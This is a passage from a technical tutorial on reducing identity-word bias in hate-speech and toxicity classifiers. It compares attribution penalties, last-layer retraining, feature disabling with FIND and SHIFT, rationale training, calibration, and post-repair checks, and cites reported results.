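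They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The penalty covered 25 group words for Gab and 10 for Stormfront, all chosen from the strongest features of a linear model. To measure false alarms, they ran the classifiers on New York Times articles containing these words, using 12,500 articles for the Gab classifiers and 5,000 for the Stormfront ones, and assumed that none was hateful.

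Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments using the original code. Each cell in the table gives the original result and then the reproduction. Recall is the share of hateful posts on Gab or Stormfront that the classifier found.

| Data | Training | False positive rate on news articles | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Ordinary BERT | 22.2%, 29.5% | 66.8%, 57.7% |
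| Gab | Group words removed | 10.2%, 15.7% | 60.1%, 56.0% |
| Gab | Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 10.6%, 9.8% | 69.7%, 60.3% |
| Gab | Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 16.8%, 25.4% | 69.0%, 66.2% |
| Stormfront | Ordinary BERT | 7.7%, 8.1% | 54.4%, 57.7% |
| Stormfront | Group words removed | 7.5%, 6.5% | 57.0%, 56.2% |
| Stormfront | Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 4.6%, 7.4% | 51.1%, 53.4% |
| Stormfront | Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 4.6%, 9.1% | 54.4%, 51.8% |

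On Gab, both studies found fewer false positives with either penalty. The simple occlusion penalty also lowered precision on Gab posts, which the table does not show. Precision fell from 69.9% to 60.6% in the original study and from 64.9% to 49.8% in the reproduction, so a larger share of the posts it flagged were not hateful. In the original study, sampling and occlusion with $\alpha = 1$ reduced the false positive rate to 9.9%, with a precision of 64.3%. Purohit and colleagues did not report this setting for Gab. Its recall was no better than that of simple occlusion, so the advantage of sampling over contexts was mainly in precision.

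The reproduction did not confirm the improvement on Stormfront. The false positive rate was 9.1% with the penalty and 8.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Purohit and colleagues still count the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced. They also say they could not confirm that sampling and occlusion gives higher recall than word removal on Gab, although they report 66.2% for sampling and occlusion and 56.0% for word removal.

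The penalty also affected some words outside the list. In the Gab model's ranking of words by importance, "mosques" dropped 260 places and "muhammad" 635, compared with 1,855 for "muslim", which was on the list. Penalizing a short list of words may therefore also reduce reliance on some of their proxies, though apparently by less than on the listed words.

### Does the penalty reduce unfairness?

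Wang and colleagues tested penalties based on several attribution methods and measured unfairness directly. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 for most methods. For each fairness measure, they kept the version with the best balance between accuracy and that measure on validation comments.

The penalties consistently narrowed the gap in false negative rates between groups. They also lowered individual unfairness for race and every group disparity for religion. Attention and the L2 version of gradient times input gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness.

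A repair can improve some fairness measures and worsen others. When the researchers penalised integrated gradients scores for race words in BERT, the gap in false negative rates shrank from 8.9 to 2.1 points and average individual unfairness fell from 3.6 to 3.0, while accuracy fell by at most one point. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, and the gap in accuracy from 1.6 to 3.3. The two 3.3-point figures are identical to two decimals in the paper, so one may be a copying error. Each figure also comes from the model version chosen for that measure, so a single version may not achieve all of the improvements.

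Combining a penalty with training on swapped comments reduced individual unfairness much more than either did alone. For race, it was 1.47 points with a gradient times input penalty, 0.55 with swapped comments and 0.001 with both. This comparison covers only individual unfairness. A model that gave every comment the same probability would also score 0, so a developer who gets such a low value should check that the model still recognises toxic comments.

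A penalty may also hide a model's reliance on a word from one attribution method without removing that reliance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested again how well attributions find unfair predictions, this time in models trained with penalties for race. Attention became much worse at finding them, especially in models trained with an attention penalty. Integrated gradients did worse after gradient-based penalties. Occlusion and the L2 versions of the gradient and gradient times input remained useful. A developer who trains with a penalty based on one attribution method should look for remaining bias with another method and confirm it with swaps.

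### Retraining the last layer

A cheaper repair keeps most of the model fixed. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of the ten CivilComments features from their search, leaving out the one that had failed the stricter test on BERT, and proceeded as follows:

1. For each feature, sort the training comments into four groups: toxic with the feature, toxic without it, harmless with it and harmless without it.
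2. Draw equally many comments from each group, and pool the samples for all the features.
3. Fit a new last layer to the pooled sample, leaving the rest of BERT unchanged.

Within each feature's sample, the feature no longer predicts the label. The procedure needs toxicity labels, but nobody has to annotate which identities the comments mention.

The researchers used such annotations only for testing. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, and measured accuracy in the worst group. For BERT, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. For RoBERTa, with all ten features, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with the same kind of retraining and hand-labelled groups.

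The worst group for ordinary BERT was toxic comments about Christians, so the 59.0% mostly reflects missed abuse rather than false alarms. The figure doesn't show how the other 15 groups changed. Some of the improvement may have come with a weaker response to the insults on the feature list, since balancing them teaches the last layer to give them less weight. A developer would normally remove the insults from the list before balancing.

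A repair that works on one task may fail on another. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer for language inference, worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. They suggest that BERT's fixed layers already separate toxic from harmless comments well, but that the shortcuts in language inference are spread over three labels and a new last layer cannot correct them.

### The cost of suppressing identity words

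Another repair in the same study had a clearer cost. A product of experts trains BERT alongside a simple model that receives only the listed features. For two classes, the combined logit during training is

$$z = z_{\text{BERT}} + z_{\text{simple}}$$

If the simple model already predicts "toxic" from an identity word, BERT gains little by learning the same association. The developer discards the simple model after training and keeps BERT.

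Ravuru and Srivastava compared their feature list with lists from three simpler methods, one of which contained only insults. With their list, BERT was 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but 0.9 to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic ones. They attribute this to stronger suppression of the association between identity and toxicity.

These differences are relative to the average of the repairs with simpler lists, not to the untreated model. BERT correctly classified 67.3% of toxic comments about Christians after this repair, compared with about 59% before any repair. The results therefore do not show that suppressing identity words makes a model miss more abuse than it did originally, but they do show a consistent trade-off between two kinds of error that both affect the same groups.

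How to weigh false positives against false negatives depends on how many comments of each kind a website receives and what happens to flagged ones. Suppose 9,000 harmless comments and 1,000 attacks mention Muslims. Lowering the false positive rate by 5 points saves 450 harmless comments from being flagged, while raising the false negative rate by 5 points leaves 50 more attacks online. If the site deletes flagged comments automatically, its managers may accept this tradeoff. If moderators read every flagged comment before acting, a false positive causes only a short delay, and the 50 attacks may matter more.

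### Disabling internal features

The repairs described so far require a list of words or patterns. A developer can also inspect the model's internal features and disable some of them. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) did this in *FIND* for convolutional networks with 30 features each. For each feature, they displayed a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. Ten crowdworkers chose the class that each cloud suggested, and the researchers disabled a feature if most of the workers disagreed with how the model used it.

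In their notation, the repaired prediction is

$$p = \text{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q) f + b\bigr)$$

where $f$ holds the feature values, $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the last layer, and $Q$ is a grid of ones and zeros. A column of zeros in $Q$ disconnects one feature. The researchers then retrained the last layer on the original data with those features still disconnected.

On biographies of surgeons and nurses, the crowdworkers' answers led to the removal of about 11 features. The summed differences between each gender's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. On abusive tweets, the same procedure increased gender bias. Many features responded to phrases that combine a gendered word with an insult, such as "these girls are terrible", and the crowdworkers had judged these features relevant to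 abuse.

One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced gender bias on the tweets but also lowered F1 by 4%. A feature that combines "girls" with "terrible" may help the classifier detect attacks on women but also cause false alarms about women, so disabling it affects both.

The approach worked better for spurious words with no legitimate role. In a model that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Gregg". Disabling about 14 features lowered F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that people would take far longer to inspect BERT, because it has 768 features before its last layer.

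SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to language models. It uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that represent a model's internal activity as many features, with only a few active at once. The user ranks these features by their effect on a classifier, reads texts that activate them, and disables the ones irrelevant to the task.

The main test was to classify short biographies as those of nurses or professors. In the training data, gender predicted the profession perfectly. A linear classifier on top of a small language model learned to use gender and reached only 63% accuracy on test data without this association. Disabling 55 features raised accuracy to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

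This task may be too easy to show that SHIFT is needed, because the developer can solve it at the level of single tokens. Disabling only ten features at the embedding layer, where the model represents individual tokens, gave 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the texts, without an autoencoder, gave 93.7%, though the classifier read an earlier layer of the language model than in the original test. At the original layer, deleting the words gave 86.5%.

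Deletion requires the developer to know which words to delete. SHIFT could in principle reveal an association that nobody had suspected. This would matter more for toxicity models, because topic and dialect can carry information about a group without naming it. The biographies are not a test of this, since the gendered words were already obvious.

### Training with human rationales

A penalty treats every use of a sensitive word the same, whereas a person can mark the particular uses that make a post hateful. Talukdar and colleagues trained RoBERTa on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which annotators had marked such words. Their loss has three parts:

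$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{rat}} L_{\text{rat}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}}$$

The rationale term $L_{\text{rat}}$ measures how well the model predicts which words the annotators marked. The adversarial term $L_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a second classifier, which predicts the target group from RoBERTa's internal representation. Training adjusts this classifier to improve its predictions and adjusts RoBERTa to make them less accurate.

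The resulting model classified posts more accurately than both BERT and ordinary RoBERTa. Agreement between its attributions and the annotators also varied less across target groups, with both integrated gradients and SHAP. Strengthening the adversarial term further narrowed the differences between groups but lowered F1 modestly.

This is evidence that the highlights became more convincing, but it doesn't show that the model became fairer, because a separate part of the network predicts the marked words and the classification need not depend on them. The two added terms may also conflict. Annotators would mark "Muslims" in "I hate Muslims", but the adversarial term trains RoBERTa to discard information about the target group. Swapping group names in harmless posts and measuring error rates on attacks would show whether training had balanced the two terms well.

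### Adjusting scores and leaving cases to people

If retraining takes months, the developer can change how the website uses the scores in the meantime. One option is abstention, in which the model leaves uncertain comments to a human moderator. Suppose moderators review every comment that the original toy toxicity model scores between 0.3 and 0.7. "I am a gay man", at 0.38, goes to a moderator, while "I am a man", at 0.12, appears at once. Nobody deletes the harmless comment, but gay users wait longer than others for their posts to appear.

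Abstention works only if the scores reflect real uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the comments it scores at 0.6 are toxic. It can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated for a group. Suppose it scores 1,000 comments at 0.6, and 100 of them mention Muslims. If 33 of those 100 and 567 of the other 900 are toxic, then 60% are toxic overall, which matches the score, but the score is nearly twice the true rate for comments that mention Muslims.

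The developer could lower the scores of all comments that mention Muslims until their average score matches the true rate of attacks among them. This takes no retraining, but it lowers the scores of attacks as well. It can correct the average error without making the model any better at telling attacks from harmless comments. The true rate also has to come from reliable labels, or the adjustment will reproduce the raters' mistakes.

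### Checks after a repair

A repair can create the same fault with another word, or reduce false alarms but make the classifier miss real attacks, so the developer has to rerun other tests as well as the one that first revealed the problem.

| Check on the old and new models | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Delete and swap the word in harmless comments | The model still relies on the word |
| Count missed attacks separately for each group | The model now ignores the target of an attack |
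| Change related words, such as "mosque" or "hijab" | The reliance has moved to a proxy |
| Compare false positive rates between groups | Swapped sentences improved, but real comments did not |
| Test comments from another website and in other dialects | The repair fits only the original data |
| Rank words with an attribution method not used in training | The penalty hid the reliance, or the model learned a new spurious feature |

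The developer should choose the threshold again before comparing error rates, because a repair can shift all the probabilities. If the new model scores every comment 0.1 lower, it will produce fewer false alarms at the old threshold without being any fairer. The final test should exclude the comments used to choose $\alpha$ or the threshold.

Samples must be large enough to show whether a repair makes the classifier miss more attacks, as well as whether it helps. With 100 attacks on a group and a false negative rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so an increase to 15% could easily be mistaken for chance. It helps to test the original and repaired models on the same attacks and to train each version several times. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, recall had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across ten runs of ordinary BERT on the Gab data, with the same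 data and method each time.
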